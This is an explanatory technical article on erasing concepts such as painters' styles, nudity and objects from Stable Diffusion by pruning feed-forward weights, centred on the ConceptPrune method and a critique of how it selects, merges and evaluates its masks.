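# Erasing concepts from image generators by pruning concept-selective neurons

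## What does it mean to erase a concept from an image generator?

Concept erasure means changing a trained image generator so that it stops producing one chosen thing, such as a painter's style, a kind of object or nudity, but keeps its other abilities. These generators are mostly text-to-image diffusion models, neural networks that start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce an image that matches a written prompt. A concept is anything that a prompt can ask for and that a viewer or a classifier can recognise in the image. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) count content categories, identities and visual attributes as concepts in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*. The concept to be removed is called the target concept.

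Some methods remove the target concept without further training. They compare how strongly units inside the network respond to prompts with and without the concept, then set a small share of the matching weights to zero. *ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2025) introduced this approach for diffusion models and tested it on painters' styles, nudity and everyday objects.

People want to erase concepts because of what image generators learn from their training data. Developers train the generators on billions of image-text pairs from the web, too many to check by hand. CompVis acknowledged in its *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* that the training data for its widely used generator contain adult material. Such images can appear even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) generated 100 images for each of 50 countries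 from prompts of the form "japanese body". A nudity detector flagged over 75% of the images for Japan, compared with an average of 35%.

Copyright and privacy are the other motives. A model trained on enough of a living illustrator's work can imitate it on request, which Chavhan and colleagues consider a threat to artists' livelihoods. Models can also reproduce copyrighted characters and the faces of real people. *VisualErase* (2026) still cites copyrighted styles, recognisable identities and explicit content as reasons for erasure. Erasure changes the finished model, which avoids cleaning the data and training again. CompVis put the training of Stable Diffusion v1 at 150,000 hours on A100 processors, and the next complaint would require another run.

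### How Stable Diffusion makes an image

Most of the research on pruning uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, two closely related models from 2022 whose weights anyone can download. Both follow the latent diffusion design from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). "Latent" refers to a compressed version of the image. An autoencoder, a separate network that compresses and restores images, shrinks each side by a factor of eight, so a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each. This reduces 786,432 numbers to 16,384, and all the heavy computation happens on the smaller grid.

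In training, the developers add random noise to the latent grid of a real image, and the denoiser, the main network, has to predict the noise from the noisy grid and the image's caption. Making a new picture runs this in reverse:

1. A text encoder, the text half of a model named CLIP, turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word).
2. The program fills the latent grid with pure random noise.
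3. The denoiser predicts the noise in the grid twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one. The program then exaggerates the difference between the two: noise = Φ(z, empty) + α·(Φ(z, prompt) − Φ(z, empty)), where Φ is the denoiser, z the grid and α a number above 1, such as 7.5.
4. The program subtracts part of this predicted noise and goes back to step 3, typically for 50 rounds.
5. The autoencoder turns the clean grid back into pixels.

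The denoiser in these models is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the grid and then enlarges it. Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use a transformer instead, but the U-Net also contains transformer blocks, 16 of them in Stable Diffusion 1.5. According to *Transformer for Stable Diffusion U-Net*, an annotated version of the code, each block runs three layers in order. Self-attention updates each cell using the other cells, cross-attention updates each cell using the prompt, and a feed-forward layer processes each cell separately. Each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it.

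Cross-attention is the only one of the three that receives the text. Rombach and colleagues write it as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, with Q = W_Q·(image features), K = W_K·(text vectors), V = W_V·(text vectors).

Each cell has a query, a row of Q, and each token of the prompt has a key and a value. The product QKᵀ scores how well each query fits each key. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a key, keeps the scores in a workable range, and the softmax turns them into shares that add up to one. The cell then takes in the values in those proportions, so if its query fits the key for "Gogh" well, it takes in mostly the value for "Gogh". The key and value projections, W_K and W_V, therefore determine how each word of a prompt can affect the picture.

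### One neuron in a feed-forward layer

The feed-forward layer has no access to the prompt. Its input z is the vector of image features at one cell of the grid, and its calculation, with small constant terms left out, has two steps:

h = σ(W1·z)

output = W2·h

The first matrix, W1, expands the input to four times its length. In the blocks that work at the finest resolution, z has 320 numbers and h has 1,280. The function σ, called GEGLU, computes two such expansions and multiplies one by a gate made from the other. The gate stays near zero when its input is negative and opens when its input is positive. The second matrix, W2, projects the 1,280 numbers back to 320.

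A neuron is one of the 1,280 hidden units. Its activation is its value h_j for a given input, which can be large, small or negative. Each neuron j has its own column of W2, column j, and the layer's output is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. A weight is a single entry of the matrix, and W2[i, j] sets how much neuron j contributes to output feature i.

A neuron with an activation of 3 whose column of weights begins 0.5, −0.2 adds 1.5 to the first output feature and −0.6 to the second. Setting the first weight to zero removes the neuron's contribution to the first feature but not to the second. The neuron is silent only if every weight in its column is zero. Chavhan and colleagues use the term "skilled neuron" for a single weight of this kind, so their method is finer-grained than the term suggests. The list of positions that a method sets to zero is its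 mask.

One neuron also has many activations for a single picture. At the finest resolution the grid has 4,096 cells, and the denoiser runs 50 times, so the neuron has more than 200,000 values on the prompted passes alone. Any method that labels a neuron "active for Van Gogh" has to reduce these values to one number.

A neuron in the feed-forward layer can respond to Van Gogh without receiving the words, because the layer comes after cross-attention in the block. Its input features already carry what the prompt has contributed, along with what earlier blocks and denoising steps have added. This is the reason to look for concepts in these layers. An edit to W_K or W_V changes what particular words contribute to the image, while an edit to W2 changes how the network processes image features, whatever words led to them.

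### Ways to keep a concept out

Five families of methods aim to keep a concept out of generated images. Filtering leaves the generator unchanged and blocks suspicious prompts or finished images, as Stable Diffusion's safety checker does. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a new objective. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) trains it to predict, for the concept's prompt, the noise for an empty prompt minus a multiple of what the concept adds. Projection editing uses a formula to change W_K and W_V so that the concept's words map to something else. Steering at run time keeps the weights unchanged and pushes the denoising steps away from a description of the unwanted content, as Safe Latent Diffusion does. Pruning sets selected weights to zero.

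Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, distinguish erasure from external filters and divide its methods into fine-tuning, closed-form editing (the projection formulas) and intervention at run time. Pruning has no category of its own in the survey. It fits awkwardly between fine-tuning and closed-form editing because it changes the weights permanently, as fine-tuning does, but without a training objective.

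For a model with open weights, where a change is made matters at least as much as how strong it is. Filters and run-time steering are extra code around the model, and a user who has the weights can leave that code out. Schramowski and colleagues gave the image site lexica.art prompts whose results the safety checker would have withheld, and the site produced the images. The checker also raised too many false alarms for the team to use it for measurement, according to the supplement to the conference version, *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023). Fine-tuning, projection editing and pruning all alter the weights themselves, so every copy of the altered weights includes the change.

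Pruning and projection editing are also training-free, meaning they make no gradient updates to the model. Chavhan and colleagues compared twelve methods on this point and found only two that qualify, their own and a projection-editing method named UCE. The term is slightly misleading, since users of a pruning method still have to run prompts through the model and tune the method's settings.

### How researchers measure erasure

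An evaluation of concept erasure has to measure what the generator can still produce as well as what it no longer can, because a generator that returned a plain grey image for every prompt would have erased the target concept completely. Li and colleagues formulate erasure as a constrained problem in which the goal is to remove as much of the target as possible, subject to limits on damage to other concepts and on how often attacks bring the target back.

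Their erasure rate is the share of images, generated from prompts that ask for the concept, in which a detector does not find it. If the detector finds a parachute in 10 of 500 images, the erasure rate is 98%. The attack success rate is the share of images in which the same detector finds the concept when the inputs are adversarial, meaning optimised to bring the concept back. Both figures depend on the detector's accuracy. Li and colleagues point out that an attack can score well by fooling the detector, so they also require that the image still fit the prompt.

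The choice of detector depends on the concept. For objects, the usual benchmark is ImageNette, a set of ten classes from the large ImageNet photo collection, including church, golf ball, chain saw and tench (a fish). Researchers generate 500 images per class and label them with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Its accuracy should fall towards zero on the erased class and stay high on the other nine. The ten classes have little in common, though, so high accuracy on the other nine is weak evidence that the generator can still produce concepts closely related to the erased one.

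Most papers test nudity erasure with I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that Schramowski and colleagues collected from real users of image generators. The prompts also cover violence and other inappropriate content, and many look harmless. A program called NudeNet searches the generated images for exposed body parts. Chavhan and colleagues found that unmodified Stable Diffusion produces nudity for 796 of the prompts, about 17%, and papers usually report how far their method reduces this count. The count depends on which body parts the researchers include. *Safe Latent Diffusion* counted only exposed genitalia, so a broader list would give a higher count for the same images.

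Style has no such clear-cut detector. Some studies train a classifier on paintings and check whether it ranks Van Gogh first, or among its top three guesses. Others rely on the CLIP score. CLIP turns an image and a text into two vectors, and the score is their similarity, usually multiplied by 100. After a painter's style is erased, the score should be low for prompts that name the painter and high for unrelated prompts. Chavhan and colleagues call this similarity "CLIP Similarity" and use "CLIP Score" for a stricter test, which penalises the edited model whenever its image fits the prompt better than the original model's image does. On that test, a higher score means more thorough erasure, so a high "CLIP Score" for an erased painter can mean successful erasure in one paper and failed erasure in another.

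General image quality has its own measure, FID (Fréchet inception distance). It runs a set of generated images and a set of real ones through an image classifier, summarises each set by the mean μ and covariance Σ of the classifier's internal features, and computes

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

A lower FID means that the two sets of images are more alike. The standard comparison uses 30,000 images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions written by people. On these captions, Chavhan and colleagues measured an FID of 14.5 and a CLIP score of 31.3 for unmodified Stable Diffusion, the baseline for the edited versions. The captions seldom mention painters, so a model could lose the styles of many painters with little change in its FID.

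Most of the tests also use prompts that name the concept. The benchmark *EMMA* (2025) adds prompts that only hint at the concept and prompts for different things that look similar. The five methods it compares struggled with both.

### From skill neurons to image generators

The idea that a few neurons carry a recognisable ability came from research on language models. In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) studied the language model RoBERTa on seven text-classification tasks. They placed a few trainable vectors in front of each sentence, kept the model's weights fixed, and recorded every feed-forward neuron's activation on those vectors. Each neuron's cut-off was its average activation over the training sentences. A value above the cut-off counted as a guess for one label, say "positive review", and a value below it as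 a guess for the other. They called the neurons whose guesses were most often right, or most often wrong, skill neurons.

On most of the seven tasks, the top neuron, or a simple classifier on a few top neurons, came close to the accuracy of the whole tuned model, though on one task it reached only 56%, compared with 70% for the tuned model.

A neuron can track a label without contributing to the model's answer. Wang and colleagues checked for this by adding random noise to the activations of the skill neurons, which reduced accuracy much more than disturbing randomly chosen neurons. Disturbing the skill neurons for one sentiment task also hurt performance on another. The neurons also did not simply react to keywords.

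Chavhan and colleagues adopted the focus on feed-forward layers and the method of comparing activations, and made the intervention permanent by zeroing weights. The approach is harder to apply to an image generator for two reasons. The language model processes a sentence once, whereas the denoiser runs dozens of times, so a unit that matters at step 3 may be inactive at step 40. Each step also starts from the output of the one before, so a small change early on can affect the finished picture.

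## How does ConceptPrune choose the weights it sets to zero?

ConceptPrune zeroes weights that contribute strongly to the picture when the prompt names the target concept, provided they contribute less when it doesn't. Chavhan and colleagues apply it to W2, the second matrix of the feed-forward layer, in all 16 transformer blocks of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They settled on W2 after trying several other matrices, which gave worse results. The procedure runs as follows:

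1. Write pairs of prompts, one with the target concept and one without it.
2. Generate an image from every prompt with the same random seed, and record the activations of every feed-forward neuron.
3. For each layer, denoising step and neuron, condense the activations into two numbers, one for the target prompts and one for the reference prompts.
4. Multiply both numbers by the size of each of the neuron's weights in W2. Every weight now has a target score and a reference score.
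5. In each row of W2, shortlist the k% of weights with the highest target scores.
6. Strike a weight off the shortlist unless its target score is higher than its reference score.
7. Merge the shortlists from the first t̂ denoising steps and set every weight on the merged list to zero.

The user chooses the prompts, k and t̂. Everything else follows from the model's own weights and activations.

### Pairs of prompts

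To erase Van Gogh's style, Chavhan and colleagues paired target prompts such as "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" with reference prompts such as "a cat", using 20 everyday nouns, including dog, chair and flower. For nudity, they paired prompts like "a photo of a naked person" with prompts like "a photo of a person". For parachutes, they paired prompts like "a parachute in a park" with prompts like "a park", using 12 different scenes.

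Both prompts in a pair use the same seed, so they start from the same random noise. Any difference in a neuron's activation at the first denoising step must therefore come from the words. The two pictures then drift apart, so a difference at step 8 is partly due to the prompt and partly due to the picture that has already begun to form.

The choice of reference prompt determines what the method treats as the concept. "A parachute in a park" adds a parachute to "a park", but it also adds a foreground object, so a neuron that responds to foreground objects in general will be more active for the first prompt. Styles have the same problem. "A cat" tends to produce something like a photograph, so comparing it with a Van Gogh prompt picks up everything that separates a Van Gogh from a photograph, including visible brushwork, which many other painters also use. A reference prompt that named another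 painter would isolate Van Gogh's style more narrowly.

In one experiment, on gender, Chavhan and colleagues used a rival concept as the reference. They paired prompts such as "a photo of a man" with "a photo of a woman", pruned the weights selected for the first set, and asked the model for pictures of people in 35 professions. They then did the same in the other direction. The pruned models reversed the person's gender in 87% of cases on average. Failures often occurred because the person had disappeared from the picture, especially for professions that the model strongly associates with one gender, such as carpenter and secretary.

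### Two numbers for each neuron

With 20 prompts, a neuron at the finest resolution has 81,920 activations at every denoising step. ConceptPrune condenses them into their ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares:

‖H_j‖ = √(sum of h_j² over all prompts and all cells)

H is the table of recorded activations, with one column for each neuron j and one row for each combination of prompt and cell. The method computes the norm of each column once for the target prompts, written ‖H*_j‖ here, and once for the reference prompts, ‖H_j‖. It does this separately for each layer and denoising step, so each neuron has a pair of norms for each of the 50 steps.

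Squaring removes the sign of an activation and gives more weight to large values. A neuron with an activation of 10 in 100 cells and zero everywhere else has a norm of 100 for that picture, while a neuron with an activation of 1 in all 4,096 cells has a norm of 64. This is useful when the object fills a small part of the image. But the norm doesn't show how a neuron's activity is spread over the prompts. A neuron that responds very strongly to one prompt out of 20 can have the same norm as one that responds steadily to all of them, although only the steady response is good evidence of a link to the concept.

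### The Wanda score

The next idea comes from a method for making language models smaller. In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) aimed to delete as many weights as possible with as little harm as possible. The standard approach deletes the smallest weights, but they pointed out that this can fail badly when some inputs are much larger than others.

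Their argument uses a unit with two inputs, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose w₁ is 0.1 and w₂ is 0.5. The standard approach deletes w₁. If x₁ happens to be 50 and x₂ only 2, however, the first input contributes 5 to the output and the second contributes 1, and w₂ is the weight to delete. Large language models have many such lopsided cases, because a few of their internal features reach about 100 times the typical size. Sun and colleagues therefore scored each weight by its own size multiplied by the norm of its input:

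S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

The name Wanda stands for "pruning by weights and activations". X_j holds the values of input j over a small set of sample texts, 128 sequences in the Wanda experiments. For W2 in an image generator, the inputs are the neurons' activations, so ‖X_j‖ becomes ‖H_j‖.

Deleting only W_ij changes output feature i by W_ij·x_j on each sample. The score, |W_ij|·‖X_j‖, is the norm of these changes across all samples. It ignores how the inputs relate to each other, so two neurons that cancel each other out or carry the same information get the same scores as if they were unrelated. Sun and colleagues showed that their formula is SparseGPT's more computationally demanding pruning formula without the terms for relations between inputs.

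Sun and colleagues used Wanda's simplified score to delete half of the weights in the linear layers of LLaMA-65B, an open language model. Its average accuracy on seven language tasks fell only from 67.0% to 66.7%, compared with 62.7% when they deleted the smallest weights instead. Wanda reduced the smallest LLaMA model's accuracy more, from 60.0% to 54.2%. Developers still use the score for compression, and *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), a paper on shrinking a Polish language model, lists it among the available methods.

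Chavhan and colleagues reversed Wanda's rule, which deletes the weights with the lowest scores because they hardly affect the output. ConceptPrune deletes the weights with the highest scores because it is meant to disrupt the output for one concept. The results on language models support only the first half of this reasoning, by showing that a model can do without many of its low-scoring weights. A high score under Van Gogh prompts means that a weight has a large effect on pictures in Van Gogh's style, but the same weight may have just as large an effect on every other picture. ConceptPrune therefore compares these scores with those under the reference prompts, to separate the weights that mainly affect Van Gogh's style from those that affect all pictures.

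Wanda prunes a network from front to back, measuring each layer's inputs after it has pruned the earlier layers. ConceptPrune instead takes all its measurements from the intact model and prunes at the end. In Chavhan and colleagues' code, one script finds the weights and a second merges the lists from different timesteps. ConceptPrune therefore chooses the weights in layer 10, for example, using activations that the layer will no longer receive once layers 1 to 9 are pruned.

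### Ranking the weights in each row

At denoising step t, the weight W2[i, j] joins the list if it meets two conditions, where S* is the target score and S the reference score:

- S*[i, j] is among the highest k% of scores in row i
- S*[i, j] > S[i, j]

Row i holds all the weights that feed output feature i. At the finest resolution, k = 2% selects about 25 of the 1,280 weights in each row, or about 8,000 of the matrix's 409,600, at each step.

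Ranking weights within rows also comes from Wanda. Sun and colleagues found it consistently better for language models than ranking across a whole layer. They saw no such advantage on image classifiers and advised others to choose the comparison group with care. The most direct evidence on diffusion models comes from *Forget-It-All* (Deng, Hui and colleagues, 2026), a later pruning method with a related score, and it suggests that the choice matters little. When all ten ImageNette classes were erased at once, the classifier still recognised the objects in 2.4% of images after ranking within rows and in 2.8% after ranking across the layer. The CLIP score on ordinary captions was slightly better for the layer-wide ranking, at 29.8 against 29.7.

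ConceptPrune ranks weights within each row, so it shortlists the same number from every row, whether or not the target concept has anything to do with that output feature or layer. Only the comparison with the reference prompts can reduce that number. Given a meaningless word, the method would still shortlist 2% of every matrix, and many of those weights would pass the comparison by chance. A mask is therefore not evidence by itself that the concept has its own neurons.

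### What the comparison with the reference compares

The condition S*[i, j] > S[i, j] looks like a comparison between two scores for a weight. Written out in full, it is

|W_ij| · ‖H*_j‖ > |W_ij| · ‖H_j‖

|W_ij| appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, leaving ‖H*_j‖ > ‖H_j‖. The result therefore depends only on whether neuron j is more active under the target prompts than under the reference prompts, so it is the same for every weight in that neuron's column. The method then uses the ranking within each row to choose which of those weights to remove.

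A single row with five neurons shows how the conditions interact. With k = 40%, the ranking shortlists two of the five weights.

| Neuron | Weight | Target norm | Reference norm | Target score | Reference score | Weight after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 3 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 9 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 3.0 | 1.0 | **0** |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
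| 5 | 0.6 | 3 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Neurons 3 and 5 have the highest target scores, 3.0 and 1.8. Neuron 3 is three times as active under the target prompts as under the reference prompts, so ConceptPrune sets its weight to zero. Neuron 5 keeps its weight because it is equally active under both sets of prompts, so its target score is not higher than its reference score. The method therefore sets only one weight in this row to zero.

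Neuron 2 also keeps its weight, although it is more than twice as active when the prompt names the concept and has the highest target norm of all five neurons. Its weight in this row is too small to put it in the top two. If its weight in another row were 0.7, its target score there would be 6.3 and that weight would probably be set to zero.

ConceptPrune removes single connections and seldom silences a whole neuron. To lose its entire column, a neuron would have to rank in the top k% of every row, which would take an exceptionally high activation. Neurons that are very active in general come closest, because the ranking depends on the size of the target norm and not on the difference between the norms.

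An apparent advantage of this is that a neuron that serves several purposes keeps most of its connections. But the connections it loses are no more specific to a concept such as Van Gogh's style than the ones it keeps, because a neuron sends the same activation to all its output features. The ranking tends to cut the connections whose weights are large compared with the others in their row. The neuron then contributes a distorted version of its usual output to every picture.

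### A comparison without a margin

A weight passes the comparison if its target norm exceeds its reference norm by any amount. Suppose neuron 5 in the example had a reference norm of 2.9 instead of 3. Its reference score would be 1.74, below its target score of 1.8. The weight would then meet both conditions, and the method would set it to zero because the neuron is about 3% more active under Van Gogh prompts.

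That removal lowers the row's response to Van Gogh prompts by 1.8, but it also lowers the response to a plain "a cat" by 1.74. The trade-off is much better for neuron 3, where the reductions are 3.0 and 1.0. ConceptPrune treats the two cases alike. A weight's reference score roughly measures how much removing the weight damages pictures unrelated to the concept, and the method only requires this score to be lower than the target score.

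ConceptPrune is especially likely to select general-purpose neurons by mistake. They are highly active for almost any prompt, so they rank near the top of many rows, and a 1% difference in their activity is then enough for the method to set those weights to zero. A longer and more specific prompt could easily cause a difference of that size for reasons unrelated to style.

Later papers make both parts of this criticism. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) lists ConceptPrune among the methods that have trouble removing one concept without affecting others, because a single neuron can encode several concepts. Deng and colleagues added the missing margin by repeating the measurement over multiple generated samples. They take the average score under the target prompts and subtract both the average under the reference prompts and one standard deviation of the reference scores. If neuron 5's reference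 scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, its excess of 0.06 would be smaller than the margin, and its weight would not be set to zero.

### Merging the denoising steps

ConceptPrune builds a separate list of weights for every denoising step, but a model has only one set of weights, and it uses the same set at every step. The method therefore merges the lists from the start of the process. A weight goes to zero if it was on the list at any of the first t̂ steps:

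pruned W2 = W2 ⊙ NOT(M at the first step OR M at the second step OR …)

M is the list for one step, written as a matrix of ones and zeros, and ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. (Read literally, the formula in Chavhan and colleagues runs over t̂ + 1 steps, while their text speaks of the first t̂.)

Because a weight is included in the merged mask if it is selected at any step, merging can only make the mask larger, and it weakens the comparison with the reference. A neuron that is equally active under both sets of prompts, apart from random variation, has about an even chance of coming out slightly higher for the target at any one step. If ten steps were independent, it would fail the comparison at all ten only once in 1,024 cases. Neighbouring steps are in fact very similar, so the real chance of failing all ten is higher, but a weight that ranks high enough still has up to ten chances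 to be selected and needs only one.

ConceptPrune chooses which weights to set to zero using the first ten of 50 denoising steps, but the model uses the pruned matrix at all 50 steps and for every prompt, including the empty one. A weight removed because it seemed to be part of Van Gogh's style at step 4 is therefore also missing at step 40, when it may be needed for something else.

Chavhan and colleagues justify using early steps by what the model does in them, but they describe this inconsistently. In one place they suggest that style and objects form early and fine detail comes later. In another they cite earlier work on pruning diffusion models, which found that early steps concentrate on local features such as edges and colours, and later steps on objects and shapes. If the second account were right, the first ten steps would be a poor place to look for an object such as a parachute.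 The support for using early steps comes from their experiments with different values of t̂.

### Settings and the size of the mask

Chavhan and colleagues used the same settings for all concepts of one kind.

| Target concept | k | t̂ |
|---|---|---|
| Styles of five painters | 2% | 10 |
| Ten ImageNette object classes | 2% | 10 |
| Nudity | 1% | 9 |
| Gender | 5% | 20 |

ConceptPrune sets k by testing values from 0.5% to 5% on two measures. The CLIP similarity between images and prompts that name the target should fall, while the CLIP similarity for a selection of COCO captions should stay high. For Van Gogh, the best balance was at 2% or 2.5%. The final evaluation of painters' styles uses the same kind of measurements, so the settings may suit it a little better than they would suit some other test. In the method's favour, the prompts that build the mask describe cats and chairs in the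 style of Van Gogh, and these are quite different from the test prompts, which are titles of paintings followed by the painter's name.

The researchers chose t̂ by eye after trying every value from 1 to 15 on two concepts, Van Gogh's style and the parachute. With too few steps the concept survived, because the mask missed some of the weights involved. Beyond ten steps the images were visibly worse in content and quality. The range of values that work is narrow, and the evidence for it is a small number of pictures.

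Chavhan and colleagues report that the resulting masks cover between 1% and 3% of the feed-forward weights open to pruning, and about 0.12% of the whole model. A single step at k = 2% can mark at most 2% of a matrix, so the upper end of the 1–3% range presumably describes merged masks. The two figures are consistent, since the 16 W2 matrices contain roughly 50 million of the denoiser's approximately 860 million weights. Two per cent of 50 million is 1 million, which is about 0.12% of 860 million.

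The early steps mostly pick the same weights. If each of ten steps had shortlisted a different 2% of the weights, the merged mask could have reached 20%, but it stays at 3% or less. The "or" therefore has only a limited weakening effect in practice.

How much a mask changes a picture depends far more on which weights it covers than on how many, so the figure of 0.12% understates the intervention. The method removes the weights with the largest effect on each output feature, and a few of those can account for much of the output. In the worked example, one weight out of five supplies 3.0 of the 7.6 points of target score in its row, or 39%. Sun and colleagues could remove half of a language model's weights with hardly any loss in performance because they removed the lowest-ranked ones.

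### Several concepts at once

To erase more than one concept, ConceptPrune makes a mask for each and merges them the same way it merges the masks from different steps. It sets a weight to zero if any concept's mask selects it. Adding a concept doesn't require measuring the earlier ones again, and the order in which concepts are added makes no difference.

The mask grows with each erased concept. Erasing ten concepts with masks of 2% each could set up to 20% of the weights in W2 to zero, or less if the masks overlap. Chavhan and colleagues warn that image quality may decline when a very large number of objects are erased.

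Overlap keeps the merged mask smaller, but a weight that appears on the lists for a church, a fish and a chain saw is unlikely to be specific to any of them. Deng and colleagues found a small group of weights that ranked highly for most or even all of the concepts they wanted to erase, and concluded that these serve image generation in general. Merging the masks removes such weights along with the others. In their test with ten object classes, using their own scores, a plain merger lowered the model's CLIP score on COCO captions from 31.4 to 28.3. Sparing the weights shared by at least 60% of the concepts raised it to 29.5, while the share of images with a recognisable target object rose only from 1.6% to 1.9%.

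### How training-free is it?

ConceptPrune makes no gradient updates. To erase one painter's style, it needs 40 images, 20 for each of two sets of prompts. Deng and colleagues measured about five minutes of processor time per concept. In the same comparison, fine-tuning methods took between seven minutes and almost 25 hours, and projection editing was faster than ConceptPrune.

Chavhan and colleagues use the term "training-free" a little loosely. They apply it to the projection-editing method UCE, but they also include UCE among "training-based approaches" that are light.

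The narrow sense leaves out the search for k and t̂. Someone has to make a mask for each candidate value, generate images with the pruned model, and judge whether the concept is gone and everything else is intact. This is a small optimisation over two numbers, guided by a person or a detector instead of a gradient. Because the scores don't depend on either setting, one recording of the activations is enough for every combination, and nearly all the extra work is generating and judging test images.

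It is less clear how often a user has to repeat the search. The ten object classes share one setting, as do the five painters, which suggests that a new painter might need no tuning. But nudity needs a different value and gender needs much higher ones, which suggests that a new kind of concept will need tuning. Later work also suggests that more tuning is needed. Deng and colleagues' method has a similar setting for the share of weights to remove, and they recommend 0.7% for seven of the ImageNette classes and 3% for the parachute, the golf ball and the gas pump. To find out which group a new object belongs to, the user prunes at the lower value and checks whether the object has gone.

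That check is easy for a golf ball, which a standard classifier can recognise, but harder for a living illustrator's style, which may have no ready-made detector. The settings also depend on the software. Chavhan and colleagues recommend a particular version of diffusers, the library that runs the model, because results may change with another. A user who updates the library may therefore have to check the pruned model again.

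## Do concepts have neurons of their own?

A concept has neurons of its own if silencing them removes the concept and changes nothing else. Chavhan and colleagues conclude that neurons in Stable Diffusion often specialise in this way. Their experiments show that zeroing a small share of the weights can remove a concept, but it is much harder to show that those weights did nothing else.

### Comparing parts of the model

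To find out where pruning works best, Chavhan and colleagues applied their selection rule not only to the second matrix of the feed-forward layer (W2), but also to the first (W1), the key and value projections of cross-attention, and the second feed-forward matrices of the text encoder. Pruning the key projections distorted objects and textures so visibly that they did not measure its effects further. The table shows the other results, averaged over four classes for objects and five painters for styles.

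| Weights pruned | Fall in nude images | Accuracy on erased objects | Accuracy on other objects | CLIP similarity for erased painters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second feed-forward matrix (W2) | 94.1% | 2.2% | 82.8% | 26.9 |
| First feed-forward matrix (W1) | 67.8% | 32.8% | 78.5% | 29.9 |
| Cross-attention values | 46.2% | 29.4% | 77.8% | 29.4 |
| Text encoder | 9.1% | 24.0% | 62.9% | 31.1 |

W2 has the best average in every column, but at least one concept is an exception. Pruning the value projections removed Salvador Dalí's style more thoroughly, with a similarity of 27.7 against 29.8 for W2.

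The comparison is not quite fair, however. Chavhan and colleagues pruned every candidate at k = 2%, a value they had tuned on W2. The value projections contain about 10 million weights and the W2 matrices about 50 million, so the same percentage removes far fewer from the value projections. The text vectors are also the same at every denoising step, so merging the lists from ten steps adds nothing for the value projections.

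Size can't explain the weaker result for W1, because W1 has about twice as many weights as W2. But the rule scores each weight by its input, and W1's inputs are image features, while the hidden neurons are its outputs. Pruning W1 this way therefore tests whether image features are specific to a concept, not whether the neurons are.

Chavhan and colleagues also compared activations directly. For each candidate layer, they computed the norm of every input under the target and reference prompts, averaged it over the denoising steps, and plotted the distribution for the top 1% of neurons. The target and reference averages differed clearly at W2 but not at the other layers. This helps explain why the rule works on W2, since it needs such a difference to separate the two sets of prompts.

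The shift in average activity is weaker evidence that the neurons are specific to the concept, because slightly higher activity in many general-purpose neurons would produce the same shift. A third set of prompts with an unrelated addition, such as "a cat on a table", would show how much of the shift comes from the style.

### Pruning the opposite weights

In another experiment, Chavhan and colleagues reversed the second condition of their rule, pruning shortlisted weights whose target score was lower than their reference score. With Van Gogh as the target, this removed the object and kept the style, whereas the normal method removed the style and kept the object.

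This is their best evidence for selectivity, because if style and objects depended on the same neurons, each cut would have damaged both. The comparison with the reference depends only on the neuron, so at any one denoising step the two cuts affect different neurons.

The evidence is a set of example pictures, though, without a count of how often the result holds. It also concerns a style and an object, and separating Van Gogh from "a cat" is easier than separating Van Gogh from Monet. A user who wants to erase one painter needs to separate that painter from other painters.

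### The 23 neurons for Van Gogh and the 14 for dogs

Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, tried a similar cut on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with neurons that they had found in a different way:

1. Generate an image from a prompt that names the concept.
2. Compute the CLIP score between the image and the prompt.
3. For the query, key and value projections of cross-attention, compute the gradient of this score, which measures how much the score would change if a weight changed slightly.
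4. Keep the units whose gradient, ignoring its sign, is more than two standard deviations above the average.

When the activations of the 23 "concept neurons" found for Van Gogh were set to zero, the model no longer painted like him, but unrelated images also got worse, including one of a realistic man. The model still drew dogs after the 14 neurons found for "dog" were set to zero.

Mansi and colleagues suggest that the Van Gogh neurons also carried information about other concepts, and that information about dogs is spread across the whole network. They use these results to argue for fine-tuning that searches again for the relevant neurons at every step.

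It is unclear how large these "neurons" are. Mansi and colleagues define them as single weights, but the key and value projections alone contain about 19 million weights, and a cut-off at two standard deviations would normally select hundreds of thousands of them. A single weight also has no activation to set to zero. The counts fit attention heads better. Each head is a parallel part of an attention layer with its own slice of the matrices, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 has eight heads in each of its 16 cross-attention layers. Counting queries, keys and values separately gives 384 units, of which 23 would be 6%. If the units were heads, each contained tens of thousands of weights, so the damage to unrelated images would be weak evidence about individual neurons.

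The selection method matters too, because a gradient predicts the effect of a small change and silencing a unit is a large one. Setting a weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 5 to zero changes the score by roughly 0.05, while setting a weight of 2 with a gradient of 0.5 to zero changes it by roughly 1. The gradient method still ranks the 0.01 weight higher. ConceptPrune's score avoids this problem by multiplying a weight's size by the activity of its neuron, but it measures the weight's contribution to one layer's output, not its effect on the finished picture.

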